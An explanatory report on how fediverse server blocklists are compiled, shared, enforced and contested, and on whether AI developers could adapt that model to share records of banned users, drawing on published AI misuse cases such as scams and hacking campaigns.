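# Fediverse blocklists as a model for sharing banned-user records among AI developers

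## What is a blocklist of servers, and how does it differ from a record of banned users?

The fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts through a common protocol, ActivityPub. Anyone can set up a server, called an instance, and each instance has its own members, rules and moderators. Mastodon is the best-known software for running one. Members of one instance can follow and reply to people on others, roughly as someone with an email address at one company can write to someone at another.

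Nobody runs the network as a whole. According to *Fediverse Blocklists* (Gehl, 2025), it consists of tens of thousands of instances, mostly volunteer-run and not for profit, with anywhere from one member to hundreds of thousands. When an instance is a source of abuse, or its administrators won't deal with abusive members, there is no central authority to complain to. Administrators of other instances can stop exchanging posts with it and tell each other that they have done so. This practice led to the shared blocklist, a list of instances published for other administrators to import or subscribe to.

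AI developers, the companies that build AI models and give users access to them, have a problem that looks similar. They ban users for fraud, hacking or planning violence, but a banned user can open an account with a competitor. Developers have no known public equivalent of the shared blocklist. Whether they could borrow the fediverse's design depends a good deal on what an entry contains, because naming a person has different consequences from naming a server.

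### What a moderator can reach

Moderation on Mastodon is always local. Mastodon's documentation explains that a moderator on one instance cannot affect a user on another, only the local copy of that user's account. The copy exists because instances send each other posts and store what they receive.

Suspending an account on Mastodon has different effects depending on whether the account is local. If a moderator suspends a local member, the account is effectively gone, along with its profile page, posts and followers. The instance keeps the data for 30 days, and the member has 20 days to lodge a single appeal. If the moderator suspends someone on another instance, that person disappears from the moderator's instance and stops following anyone there, but carries on as before everywhere else. In Takahē, another program for running fediverse servers, action against a remote identity also doesn't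 spread to other servers, so the limit seems to come from the network's design rather than from Mastodon in particular.

Moderating remote users one at a time gets exhausting when dozens of them come from a single instance, so Mastodon also lets administrators act against a whole instance, at three levels of severity. They can reject its images and other files. They can "limit" it, which hides its posts from people who do not follow their authors. Or they can "suspend" it, which blocks all exchange with it. Most people on the network call this defederation. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, written for members of the project's own two instances, describes defederation as a step for when the server itself is the source of the problem.

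Defederation removes every follow between members of the two instances, and lifting the block later does not restore them, according to Fedi.Tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon*. By default, people on the suspended instance can still view posts from the instance that suspended them, unless its administrator changes a setting, according to Mastodon's documentation. This qualifies the account from Hachyderm (2024), an instance that publishes guides for moderators, that members on either side can no longer see each other's posts.

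A blocklist is a file of server names, perhaps with a comment on what is wrong with each. An administrator downloads it, unticks any servers they don't want to block, and imports the rest. List operators, the people or bodies that compile and publish these files, often work from blocks already made by administrators they trust. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these lists from an older kind, which users of centralised social media shared to block individual people. An AI developer's record of banned users would have more in common with the older kind.

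### What an AI developer's ban takes away

A person with a consumer account uses a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude through a chat window, sometimes for a monthly fee. The developer's usage policies prohibit some uses, and a ban closes the account. OpenAI finds violations through automated systems, human review and user reports, according to its policies as quoted in SlashGear's *Can You Get Banned From Using ChatGPT?*

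Business customers mostly reach the model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The customer may be one programmer or a firm whose product serves thousands of people who have never signed up with the developer. If the developer bans that firm, whatever the firm built on the model stops working.

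The two kinds of account often appear in the same case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, for which the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scam's staff used ChatGPT by hand to write and translate messages to Indonesian men, while an automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist. In *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, an unverified post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that a termination email concerned a company's API organisation but that a personal subscription also stopped working. Anyone writing a ban record for that case would have to decide whether the entry named the company, the person or both.

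Stolen API keys make it harder to identify the user a ban record should name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on keys stolen from other customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. A ban record based only on account details would have named the victims of the theft.

Such cases are not rare. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and it included only those with enough detail to study.

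Banning an account also doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse-scanning systems flagged a user in British Columbia in June 2025, and that the company banned her account without referring her to the police. The following February she killed eight people. OpenAI later said she had got around the ban with a second account, Fortune (2026) reported. This failure happened within one company, before the question of telling a rival arose. In another case, a woman sued OpenAI over a former partner who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. She asked the company to block his account and prevent him from opening new ones. OpenAI agreed to the block but rejected her other requests, according to The Decoder.

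### Two people who move on

Suppose a member of an instance called Alder harasses other members, and Alder's moderators suspend him. He signs up on a second instance, Birch, and resumes the harassment, which Gehl describes as a familiar problem. Alder's moderators can block his new account from Alder, which works until he makes another. They can also report him to Birch's moderators, the only people able to remove him from Birch. If Birch does nothing, Alder can defederate it and warn others through a hashtag such as #fediblock or a shared blocklist. If a third instance, Cedar, imports that blocklist, he can no longer reach Cedar's members from Birch, even though he has never contacted them.

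The blocklist stops him only while he uses Birch. The entry names Birch and contains nothing about him, so the block does not follow him if he moves to a fourth instance or starts his own. One of Gehl's interviewees estimated that a troll could buy a cheap domain name, rent a cheap server and be shouting slurs within 20 minutes. The list does make Birch useless to him as a base. It presumably also gives Birch's administrators a reason to remove him, since the block applies to all their other members too.

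Suppose a fraudster uses one developer's chatbot to write scam messages. The developer notices and closes her account, and she signs up with a rival the same afternoon. The rival sees an ordinary new customer with an email address and a payment card. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which found that paying customers often switch or cancel. The rival has to discover the fraud for itself, after she has started writing scam messages again.

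How often this happens is hard to say. Public evidence shows people using several developers' models, which is not quite the same as moving to one after a ban by another:

- OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use more than one model.
- OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had earlier disrupted was the same one that Anthropic had flagged, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). That suggests the actor used both services. It doesn't establish that OpenAI's ban sent the actor to Anthropic.
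- A hacker who attacked Mexican government agencies used Claude and supplemented it with ChatGPT, Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports. Both belonged to a single campaign.

The clearest example of someone carrying on elsewhere began in October 2025, when a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operation's own machines. A ban record shared among developers could not stop the operation from using those models, because nobody has to sign up for a model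 that they run themselves.

### Listing a server and listing a person

A server's name is its address. It is public, it identifies the same server to every administrator, and changing it breaks the server's connections to the rest of the network, so a blocklist entry either matches a server or doesn't. People have no equivalent identifier. They can get new email addresses for free, and a business can trade under several names. Even Takahē, a fediverse server program, distinguishes a user, meaning a set of login details, from the identities under which people post. One user can have several identities, and five people can share one identity. An entry about a person can therefore fail to match that person or match somebody else. It is also subject to personal data law, which mostly doesn't apply to entries about servers.

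Defederation affects everyone on the blocked instance, including those who did nothing wrong, but each of them loses only part of what they had. The harasser on Birch keeps his account, his posts and his followers on every instance that has not blocked Birch. The loss becomes severe when the largest instances also block an instance, since, as Zhang and colleagues point out, that cuts its members off from much of the network. An AI ban applies to one person or organisation and removes their access to the whole service. If all the big developers acted on the same record, one wrong entry could shut somebody out of most of the leading models at once.

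The comparison with the fediverse fits some API customers better than it fits individuals. A firm that serves its own users through a single account is probably the closest AI equivalent to an instance, because banning the firm cuts off all its users, whatever they did.

The two lists also differ in whom they protect. Instances exchange posts by default, so abuse from Birch can reach Cedar's members, and Cedar blocks Birch to protect them. AI developers' services don't need to be connected, so a user banned by one developer poses no risk to another until she signs up there. A record of her ban would mainly help other developers predict how she would behave as their customer. Her victims often have no relationship with either company. The Cambodian scam, for example, reached its targets through social media advertisements and Telegram. A developer that turns such a user away is mostly protecting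 people who are not its customers, which is a good reason to do it but a weaker commercial motive than Cedar's.

Server blocklists and banned-user records differ most in the evidence behind them. Much fediverse abuse happens in public posts, so a list operator can publish a receipt, such as a link or a screenshot, that a sceptical administrator can check. But Hachyderm (2024), in the first part of its moderation series, points out that a harasser can restrict a reply to followers only in a way that lets only the harasser and the target see it. AI misuse is normally private because it takes place in a conversation between one user and one company's model. OpenAI's main evidence about the romance scam was what the scammers had typed, and the company could not verify their apparent boasts of hundreds of targets and thousands of dollars a day. A rival developer would have had less evidence. Some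 operations do leave public traces, and OpenAI's investigators found hashtags and memes from the Takaichi campaign on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, but an outsider could not have told from the memes who had been using ChatGPT.

### Who observes, who lists and who enforces

Any system of this kind needs somebody to observe the abuse, somebody to list the offender, and somebody to enforce the listing by refusing a connection or an account. On the fediverse, three different parties often do these jobs. A target or a moderator on Alder observes the harassment, a list operator publishes Birch's name, and Cedar's administrator decides whether to block Birch. When an administrator imports a list, Mastodon leaves unticked any server that the administrator's own server already has connections with, so the administrator has to choose deliberately to block it.

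For the most part, an AI developer uses its own systems and staff to spot misuse, keeps its own record and closes the account itself. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and hopes its published cases will help other developers recognise similar patterns, but each company still decides for itself whom to ban.

Sometimes an outsider takes over one of the jobs. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that in the Mexican case a security firm, Gambit Security, studied the hacker's work and contacted OpenAI, which said it had banned the hacker's accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts on its own service. The security firm was the observer and the two companies were the enforcers, with no shared list between them. In the harassment lawsuit, the observer was the alleged victim. Bloomberg's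 *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing, so a court made the decision and the company carried it out.

Under a shared ban record, a developer would routinely refuse customers because of another developer's entry, without having seen the conversations behind it. It would have to take the entry largely on trust, and if a customer disputed the refusal, it would have no evidence of its own to review. By contrast, Cedar's administrator can usually read some of Birch's posts before blocking the server.

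## How are fediverse blocklists compiled, shared and enforced?

When Alder's moderators defederate Birch, their decision binds nobody but Alder. Before it becomes a block on a thousand other instances, several more people have to act, although scripts now do much of the work:

1. Alder lets other people read its list of blocked servers, either publicly or with an access token.
2. A list operator collects the lists of Alder and other instances and counts how many of them block Birch.
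3. If enough of them do, the operator adds Birch to a file and publishes it, perhaps after looking at Birch first.
4. Other operators merge that file into their own.
5. Administrators import one of the files or subscribe to it, and their instances stop exchanging posts with Birch.

Alder's moderators saw what Birch's members were posting. The thousandth administrator may know only that Birch is on a list.

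### What the file contains

A blocklist file has one row per server. FediBlockHole, a free program that merges these files and applies them to Mastodon instances, needs only two fields in each row: the server's domain name and a severity. The severity can be "suspend", which means defederation, "silence", an older name for Mastodon's limit, or "noop", which blocks nothing but allows a comment.

The other fields are optional. One makes Mastodon reject the server's images and other media, which is useful alongside a limit but redundant alongside a suspension, since a suspended server's posts don't arrive. Another makes Mastodon ignore abuse reports from that server. A row can also hold a public comment, a private comment for moderators, and a setting that partly hides the server's name when the instance publishes its blocks.

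None of these fields records how the operator chose the entries, so an administrator has to find and read the operator's documentation to learn the criteria. Gehl counts the omission of selection criteria among three problems with making any list. The other two are that lists are binary and that they can grow. The choice between a limit and a suspension makes an entry slightly less binary.

Seirdy, who moderates the instance pleroma.envs.net, publishes several blocklists that contain a few fake servers as a check on whether other moderators review the lists before importing them (*My Fediverse blocklists*, 2023). The documentation asks readers to delete or alter these entries first. If a large instance's blocklist still contains them unaltered, Seirdy suggests assuming that its moderators aren't doing their jobs.

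When an administrator imports a file through Mastodon's interface, the page of tick boxes is the last chance to avoid cutting existing connections. For moderation actions in general, Mastodon 5.0 puts all the options on a single page and explains what each will do once the moderator confirms it (Mastodon, 2026).

According to Fedi.Tips, Mastodon administrators can also turn on "limited federation mode", which blocks every server except those on an allowlist they choose.

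### Who decides what goes on a list

Some operators compile their blocklists mostly by counting other people's blocks, while others rely mostly on their own judgment. The best-known lists come from Seirdy, The Bad Space project, Oliphant.Social, and IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators.

| List | What puts a server on it |
|---|---|
| Tier-0 (Seirdy) | At least 15 of 27 chosen instances block it, and so does Seirdy's own instance |
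| FediNuke (Seirdy) | Seirdy picks it from Tier-0 as one of the worst |
| The Bad Space | Contributing instances have acted against it; a "heat rating" reflects how many |
| Tier 0 (Oliphant) | It appears on any of four other lists |
| Do Not Interact, or DNI (IFTAS) | IFTAS reviews it and judges it high-risk |
| CARIAD (IFTAS) | At least 51%, 66% or 80% of the large instances that IFTAS watches block it |

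Tier-0 depends on Seirdy's judgment as well as on vote counts. Seirdy picks the 27 source instances by hand and expects them to moderate actively, update their blocklists more than once a month, and already block at least half of FediNuke. A server with ten votes instead of the usual 15 can be added after extra review. Five votes can be enough if the same people run another listed server and several administrators approve. A server that endangers even well-defended instances, for example by publishing people's private details with its staff's approval, can be added immediately. Seirdy has also left off a few controversial servers that had plenty of votes. The list has more than 350 entries, which Seirdy thinks is a bit much for instances with relaxed moderation.

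Seirdy recommends FediNuke to people who are wary of imported lists. According to the documentation, severity determines which instances go on FediNuke, while consensus determines which go on Tier-0. Notoriety and the likelihood of causing trouble for people on other instances also count, so a dreadful instance that rarely affects them may not be included.

The Bad Space focuses on servers that put marginalised communities at risk, and it has caused some bitter disputes. Administrators can use its heat ratings to choose their own consensus threshold, the share of sources that must agree before a server is blocked.

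Oliphant's method has changed the most. The project used to pool the blocks of trusted instances and publish them in numbered tiers. According to Seirdy, who worked on the lists for a time, tiers 1, 2 and 3 required progressively less consensus, so each list was longer than the last. A "unified max" list included every entry from every trusted source. One source was a single-user instance whose owner had blocked some servers out of discomfort with discussions of sex and romance. Such blocks are harmless on a personal instance, and Tier-0's threshold kept them off that list, but several entered unified max, where they risked hurting sex-positive queer communities. Oliphant removed the source and stopped publishing unified max. Seirdy had encouraged people to use the list and accepts much of the blame.

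Oliphant.Social has stopped counting votes. It now combines Seirdy's Tier-0, a starter list called Garden Fence and two IFTAS lists into one file, and relies on those lists' own thresholds.

One of those IFTAS lists is DNI, whose entries are labelled by type of harm. The other covers abandoned servers and dedicated spam services. For this list, IFTAS says reviewers first report spam accounts to the server and watch for a response. If nothing has happened after seven days, they contact the administrator over the network, and after seven more days they try email.

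IFTAS compiles CARIAD from the blocks on large Mastodon instances that together host about half of all Mastodon accounts, and gives each instance one vote. To be included as a source under the list's policy, an instance must have been running for at least six months, have blocks in place and not be on an IFTAS list itself. IFTAS acknowledges in the policy that this selection creates bias. The sources come from North America, Western Europe and Southeast Asia, and big instances tend to preserve relationships rather than block, though they hesitate less to block small servers. IFTAS warns that CARIAD does not protect LGBTQ people or other marginalised groups, and recommends it only as a first step for new administrators.

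Big instances also often disagree about which servers to block. When IFTAS wrote the policy, fewer than 10% of the blocks it observed appeared on more than half of the source lists, and no server appeared on all of them. Even the 51% tier would therefore leave out most of the servers that at least one source had blocked.

Agreement can be very high in extreme cases. In November 2026 the FBI seized the domain of a Mastodon server that hosted explicit and potentially illegal content. IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) reports that 92.6% of the services it monitors already blocked the domain, which is above all three CARIAD thresholds.

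### When sources copy each other

A count of sources is only good evidence if the sources make up their minds separately. Take 27 source instances and a harmless server that each of them has a one in ten chance of blocking by mistake. The one in ten is invented, but it shows how the arithmetic works. If the mistakes are independent, the number of wrongful blocks follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 15 or more is

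Σ C(27, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 15 to 27,

which comes to about 5 in a billion.

Now suppose that 14 of the 27 instances import the same outside list without checking it, and that this list has a one in ten chance of wrongly including the server. If the list does include it, the server gets 14 votes at once and needs only one more from the other 13 instances. The chance that at least one of those makes its own mistake is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. The harmless server therefore ends up on the final blocklist with probability 0.1 × 0.75, or about 7.5%. A wrongful listing is now roughly 14 million times as likely, even though the threshold is still 15 of 27.

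Raising the threshold reduces the risk only gradually, to 3.8% with 16 required votes and 1.3% with 17. Discarding the copies works much better. If the operator treats the 14 copying instances as one source, 14 independent sources remain, and requiring eight of them to agree reduces the risk to about 17 in a million. An operator is therefore better off with fewer sources whose blocks they can trace than with many they know little about.

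Even moderators who import no blocklists are never fully independent of each other. They follow the same hashtags and probably trust some of the same people, so a false rumour can reach many of them in one afternoon.

Seirdy has tried to account for copying between blocklists. When a new source's blocklist looks too much like Tier-0 or another source's blocklist, Seirdy may raise the number of votes required, which is why the threshold is 15 rather than 13 or 14. In an earlier version of the documentation, it was 11 of 20, a bare majority. Judging by the arithmetic above, one extra vote is a modest correction. Tier-0's better protection is probably that every entry must also be on Seirdy's own blocklist, whose entries Seirdy has reviewed by hand.

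That requirement also makes it easier for a server to get off the list, which counting makes harder. If enough instances block a server, it appears on a shared blocklist. More instances then import the block, so the next count is even higher. Seirdy calls this a "self-fulfilling point of no return". Because a server can stay on Tier-0 only while it is on Seirdy's list, one that has reformed needs to convince only Seirdy.

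IFTAS says a similar drift may occur in CARIAD, with some servers slowly progressing to 100% agreement as sources block them because CARIAD lists them. It says it will monitor this and act as needed, and it reviews entries before listing them. But a server may be in the 80% tier rather than the 51% tier because it has been on the list for longer, not because there is more evidence against it.

High thresholds can also leave out abusive servers. If each of 27 independent sources has a 50% chance of having blocked an abusive server, a list that requires 15 votes will include it only about 35% of the time. Operators who care most about protecting vulnerable members have reason to require fewer votes, or to review servers themselves instead of relying on votes.

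AI developers would have trouble using a count like this. Moderators on dozens of instances can see the same public posts, but a fraudster may have been a customer of only one developer, so the others would have no evidence on which to base a vote.

### Merging lists and applying them

FediBlockHole automates blocklist imports, which are tedious to do by hand if the lists change every week. The administrator names the sources, which can be published files or the blocklists of other instances, and the program downloads and merges them. With a threshold of two, for example, it keeps only servers that appear in at least two sources.

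Source blocklists often differ in how severely they treat the same instance. If one lists an instance for limiting and another for suspension, FediBlockHole suspends it by default, but administrators can choose to apply the milder option instead. They can also keep a local allowlist, which overrides every source. The documentation recommends that administrators include their own instance on it to avoid blocking it by accident.

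FediBlockHole then sends the merged list directly to one or more instances, so nobody sees Mastodon's page of tick boxes. Its safeguard is to delay suspensions that would break existing connections. If anyone on the instance follows an account on a server due for suspension, the program by default only limits that server, then suspends it once no follows remain. The delay gives people on that server time to move elsewhere and take their followers with them.

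The copying problem can return at this stage. Oliphant's current file includes everything on Seirdy's Tier-0, so if an administrator subscribes to both and sets a threshold of two, every Tier-0 entry passes automatically because Seirdy's judgement is counted twice.

FediBlockHole also used to add and update blocks without ever removing any, so a block could remain after every source list had dropped it. One remedy is to delete blocks that no longer appear in a source, provided FediBlockHole added them in the first place. But according to its draft documentation for such a feature, if a source's website goes down for an hour, all its entries seem to have disappeared, and the program might unblock hundreds of abusive servers. Seirdy works around the limits of plain files by publishing a separate list of retractions, which are servers removed from Tier-0. This list leaves out servers that no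 longer exist and those whose administrators would rather not draw attention to themselves.

### FIRES and the problem of taking things back

FIRES (Fediverse Intelligence Replication Endpoint Server) is a protocol for publishing moderation advice along with its history. Emelia Smith developed it under a grant that ran from February 2024 to January 2026, according to NLnet's *FediMod FIRES*. A list operator publishes a dataset on a FIRES server. A subscriber's software downloads the whole dataset once, then periodically downloads only the changes. It records where it stopped, so it can catch up after a missed day.

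Each change is one of four types:

- A recommendation proposes a policy towards a server. The policies are accept, filter, reject and drop. Filtering lets the server through with restrictions, such as ignoring its abuse reports.
- An advisory passes on a concern without proposing a block.
- A retraction withdraws an earlier entry.
- A tombstone marks the clean-up of an old record, and subscribers can ignore it.

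Subscribers apply the changes in order, and each new recommendation about a server replaces the previous one. If an operator recommends dropping Birch, then filtering it, then accepting it, the subscriber should end up accepting Birch without restrictions. Mastodon's own actions are less fine-grained, so FediBlockHole's draft support for FIRES turns both "drop" and "reject" into a suspension and "filter" into a limit.

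An early draft of the FediBlockHole feature proposed in *FIRES Integration* (sgrigson, 2026) would have removed any block that a trusted dataset retracted, no matter who had added it, unless another source still recommended it. Smith replied that the program should first check whether the dataset had ever recommended the block. Otherwise, one operator's change of mind could undo another's advice. The revised draft records the dataset's address in the block's private comment and removes a retracted block only if the address matches and no other source still recommends it. Blocks also stay in place when a dataset goes offline, which no longer counts as a retraction.

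Entries can also carry labels from a shared vocabulary, such as "spam" or "hate speech". An administrator can then follow an operator's advice on racism but ignore its advice on spam. IFTAS publishes one vocabulary and Garden Fence has its own. Seirdy refuses to use tags because they "remove nuance", and prefers to describe each server in ordinary sentences. Labels are easier for a program to filter than sentences, but they give an administrator little to check or dispute.

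FIRES can hold entries about individual accounts as well as servers, so it is closer to a record of banned users than ordinary blocklists are. But each account entry identifies an account by its address, so the account's owner can evade it by opening another account. FediBlockHole's draft skips these entries because it relies on a Mastodon function that can block only whole servers.

FediMod's *FIRES* describes the protocol as a source of advice, says it is not designed for creating denylists (blocklists), and says moderators "should always make the final decision". People have nevertheless started by filling it with existing blocklists. In *FIRES allows for advisories against Fediverse actors, as well*, oli announced a server that converts these lists into FIRES datasets. They include IFTAS's DNI and abandoned-server lists, Seirdy's FediNuke and a version of The Bad Space with a 90% threshold.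 oli says that even a recommendation to drop a server is only a suggestion, but that software could let administrators accept such suggestions automatically.

### Subscriptions built into Mastodon

Until recently, a Mastodon administrator who wanted a blocklist to update automatically needed an outside program such as FediBlockHole. Mastodon's April 2026 announcement, *Sovereign Tech Agency funding*, describes a €614,000 agreement with a German public funder to improve the software. The planned improvements include subscriptions to shared blocklists and support for FIRES, both due by the end of 2026. Administrators would be able to apply a list automatically or review it as a set of suggestions.

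Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, July 2026* (2026) says the developers were ready to start on the funded projects by July. Version 5.0, released on 2 December, includes what Mastodon calls the first step of block and allow list synchronisation. Mastodon's description of this step doesn't mention FIRES. The feature is behind an experimental setting for "adventurous" administrators to try, and the project plans to make it available to everyone in the next release. So as of early December 2026, most Mastodon administrators still don't have built-in subscriptions.

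Some other fediverse programs introduced automatic blocklist imports earlier. PeerTube, which hosts videos, added subscriptions to shared blocklists in the summer of 2026 (Hof, *Fediverse News*, 2026). GoToSocial, a lightweight alternative to Mastodon, can also import lists automatically, and IFTAS's *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition* (2026) singles out its implementation for praise.

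The forum software NodeBB uses IFTAS's DNI and abandoned-server lists by default, one of its developers told oli. At the time, it had no milder option than suspending the listed servers. A default like this protects new administrators who have never heard of blocklists and would otherwise be exposed to the worst servers from their first day. It also gives IFTAS influence over instances whose administrators never chose to trust it.

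## How are fediverse listings contested, and what do blocklists achieve?

An administrator whose server is on a shared blocklist has no official body to appeal to. They can write to the list operator, try to persuade the instances that blocked them, or argue their case in public. List operators expect complaints. Gehl interviewed the people behind The Bad Space, Oliphant's lists and IFTAS about three problems he sees in any blocklist: the criteria are missing, a server is either listed or not with nothing in between, and the list grows.

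### How list operators answer their critics

When a blocklist file contains no criteria, people tend to blame whoever compiled it. Ro, who developed The Bad Space, told Gehl that much of the hostility was about who he was to decide. Operators respond by pointing to their documentation and to the several administrators whose blocks they combine, and IFTAS also publishes audit logs. These explain how a list works in general, but an administrator whose server is on it probably wants to know what their members did and who saw it.

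The operators largely accept that blocking is crude. Ro said that a block "disconnects everything", and Jaz-Michael King, who founded IFTAS, called blocklists "a terrible tool". To address this, they let administrators choose between thresholds. This choice does little for a server that half the sources have blocked, because every instance with a low threshold still cuts that server off completely.

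Operators offer appeals so that lists don't just keep growing. Oliphant's process was informal: "You make amends." If eight of ten source instances blocked a server and its administrator persuaded one of them to lift the block, the server moved from Tier 0, the list with the most agreement, to Tier 1. Oliphant said that few people tried this and that many repeated the behavior that had got them listed.

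One advantage of making amends is that the person to convince often saw the original behaviour. But the listed server's administrator has to know whom to approach, and Zhang and colleagues found that Seirdy's Tier-0 and Garden Fence do not disclose their source instances. For those lists, the administrator has to go through the list's operator or search other instances' published blocks for their own server's name.

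The Bad Space has a more formal procedure. The administrator fills in a form, members of the collective that produced the listing interview them, and the collective votes. IFTAS also has a written appeals procedure, and King told Gehl that an organisation that advises people to sever human connections has a duty to tell them when to restore those connections. IFTAS can do this by retracting an entry, but only administrators who subscribe to updates receive the retraction.

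List operators respond to the spread of lists by saying that nobody has to use them. Oliphant tells administrators in the introduction to his lists that they are responsible for every block on their server, however it got there. King said that people who dislike IFTAS's work should not use it. But the administrator of a listed server can't opt out when others import the list, and some administrators import lists without deciding to, as with NodeBB's default blocklists.

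Administrators do seem to lift blocks sometimes, but how often is unclear. Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, collected 7,445 public records of defederation and excluded 1,347 (about 18%) because they did not last 92 days. Some of the excluded records may have disappeared because the blocking server closed or stopped publishing its list, so the share of real reversals is probably lower.

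### What moderators publish, and what they worry about

Most instances don't tell the public whom they block. Zhang and colleagues started with about 8,700 Mastodon instances, kept the 1,807 that had at least ten active users, and collected the blocklists on their "About" pages. Only 364 of the 1,807 (20.1%) published a blocklist, and only 169, fewer than one in ten, gave reasons for their blocks.

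Among instances with at least 1,000 active users, 45.3% published their blocklists, compared with 13.9% of those with 10 to 24. Spam was the most common reason for blocking, mentioned by 118 of the 169 instances, followed by harassment or trolling (85), bots (80) and hate speech (64). Forty instances gave Facebook or its owner Meta as a reason, which looks more like an objection to a company than a finding of misconduct.

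The researchers also interviewed 12 people from seven countries, nearly all of whom ran or moderated Mastodon instances. Some preferred to block early. One said that blocking an instance by mistake was "not the end of the world", because somebody would complain and the connection could then resume. Another said they would end up blocking certain instances anyway, because within months people from those instances would harass members of the interviewee's own.

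Others worried more about false positives. One participant objected to using "someone else's moral judgment" to block an entire community. Another feared that organised groups would get queer people blocked through mass complaints, as they already do on other social media. A third called blocking a serious responsibility and preferred to check each server by hand, but would consider importing a list if neo-Nazi instances appeared faster than one person could deal with them.

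If a moderator fails to block an abusive server, their own members suffer and complain. If they block a harmless one, most of the people affected belong to another server and may never find out why they stopped hearing from friends. This gives moderators a reason to block too much, especially when they are short of time. An AI developer that refused customers because a rival had reported them would also mainly hurt people who weren't already its customers, although, unlike a moderator, it would lose revenue by doing so.

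Twelve interviews can't show how common each view is, but a larger set of interviews had similar findings. In a 2024 report on how administrators govern their servers, Kissane and Kazemi described shared blocklists as "a necessary but flawed tool". Gehl quotes their finding that no administrator they spoke to was "unreservedly positive" about the lists, and says it matches what he has seen in his years on the network.

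### #FediBlock and the trouble with receipts

The hashtag #FediBlock is older than the best-known shared lists. The Nexus of Privacy's *Mastodon and today's ActivityPub Fediverse are unsafe by design* quotes the hashtag's creator, the artist Marcia X, on how it started. A user of mastodon.social was sexually harassing women and other feminine people with prominent accounts. Moderators suspended him three or four times, and each time he opened another account. In 2017 Marcia X began posting warnings under the hashtag so that people could follow them in one place, and a friend called Ginger spread the word.

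The original problem was a banned person who kept coming back, which is closer to the problem AI developers face than most fediverse blocking is. Administrators soon used the hashtag mainly to warn each other about whole servers, and similar hashtags helped them coordinate blocks. When Gab, a far-right social network, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, most of the fediverse quickly defederated from it.

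Anybody can post to the #FediBlock hashtag, which makes it fast and hard to control. A reader who doesn't know the person posting can't easily tell whether the post is a fair warning or is motivated by a grudge. Mastodon's search has historically been weak, so administrators may have trouble finding the original post that explains why others blocked a server. People have also flooded the hashtag with irrelevant posts, some in protest and some for fun. Administrators disagree about whether this flooding is a joke or an attack on a safety tool.

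Many #FediBlock posts include receipts, which help but have limits. Sven Slootweg, quoted by The Nexus of Privacy, points out that administrators often block a server because its staff refused to reconsider something when approached. No single post shows such a refusal. Publishing a receipt can also expose the person who posts it to legal risk or more abuse. Welsh Pixie, a moderator of the instance mastodon.art, recalled that when targets of one harassment campaign posted evidence, their harassers accused them of "screenshot dunking" and attacked them until many stopped posting it.

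A server has no obvious way to settle a complaint against it. Tech.LGBT, an instance for LGBT people, was the subject of a #FediBlock post in February 2023. Its moderators changed how they worked but didn't announce it, hoping people would notice the improvements. Seven months later, when Tech.LGBT was also involved in a much bigger argument, another post raised the matter again, and the moderators responded publicly in Tech.LGBT's *Addressing Moderation Concerns* (2023). No one had the authority to declare the February complaint settled.

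### The dispute over The Bad Space

Ro and Marcia X had previously run Play Vicious, one of the few Black-led instances on the fediverse, which closed in 2020 after a long harassment campaign. Experiences like this led to The Bad Space, which was meant to list a server only if at least two source instances had acted against it. In mid-September 2023, a software bug removed that condition, and the site listed dozens of servers that only one source had limited or suspended.

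The listed servers included Tech.LGBT and girlcock.club, an instance that trans women run for trans people. One source had limited girlcock.club because of its "unfortunate branding". The site did not show whether a source had limited or suspended a server, or that a bug was involved. To visitors, a project that promised to protect marginalised people appeared to be warning about trans communities.

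The fullest account is The Nexus of Privacy's *It's possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist*, whose author supports the project and advises IFTAS. It reports that Ro quickly acknowledged the bug and fixed it about a week later. He also dropped the source that had objected to girlcock.club's name. The site then began showing how many sources had acted against each server and what they had done. According to this account, nobody was using The Bad Space as a blocklist at the time, so the mistake didn't cut any connections between servers.

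Critics still had reason to be alarmed. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023) describes an earlier Twitter blocklist, run by the actor Wil Wheaton, that included many trans people who had done nothing wrong. One user wrote at the time that independent trans artists on the list had lost all their income from online sales. People who remembered this had little reason to wait to find out whether the new listings were accidental.

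They also worried about how The Bad Space would be used. Ro had just proposed the Federation Safety Enhancement Project (FSEP), with funding from the Nivenly Foundation. It would have helped administrators manage blocklists and warned users when a follow request came from a server with a bad record. The first version was to rely on The Bad Space's data. Some critics feared that Mastodon would build the list into every new instance. One described The Bad Space as "pure concentrated transphobia". Another, replying to Tech.LGBT's moderators, accused Ro of using tropes associated with transphobia, intentionally or not.

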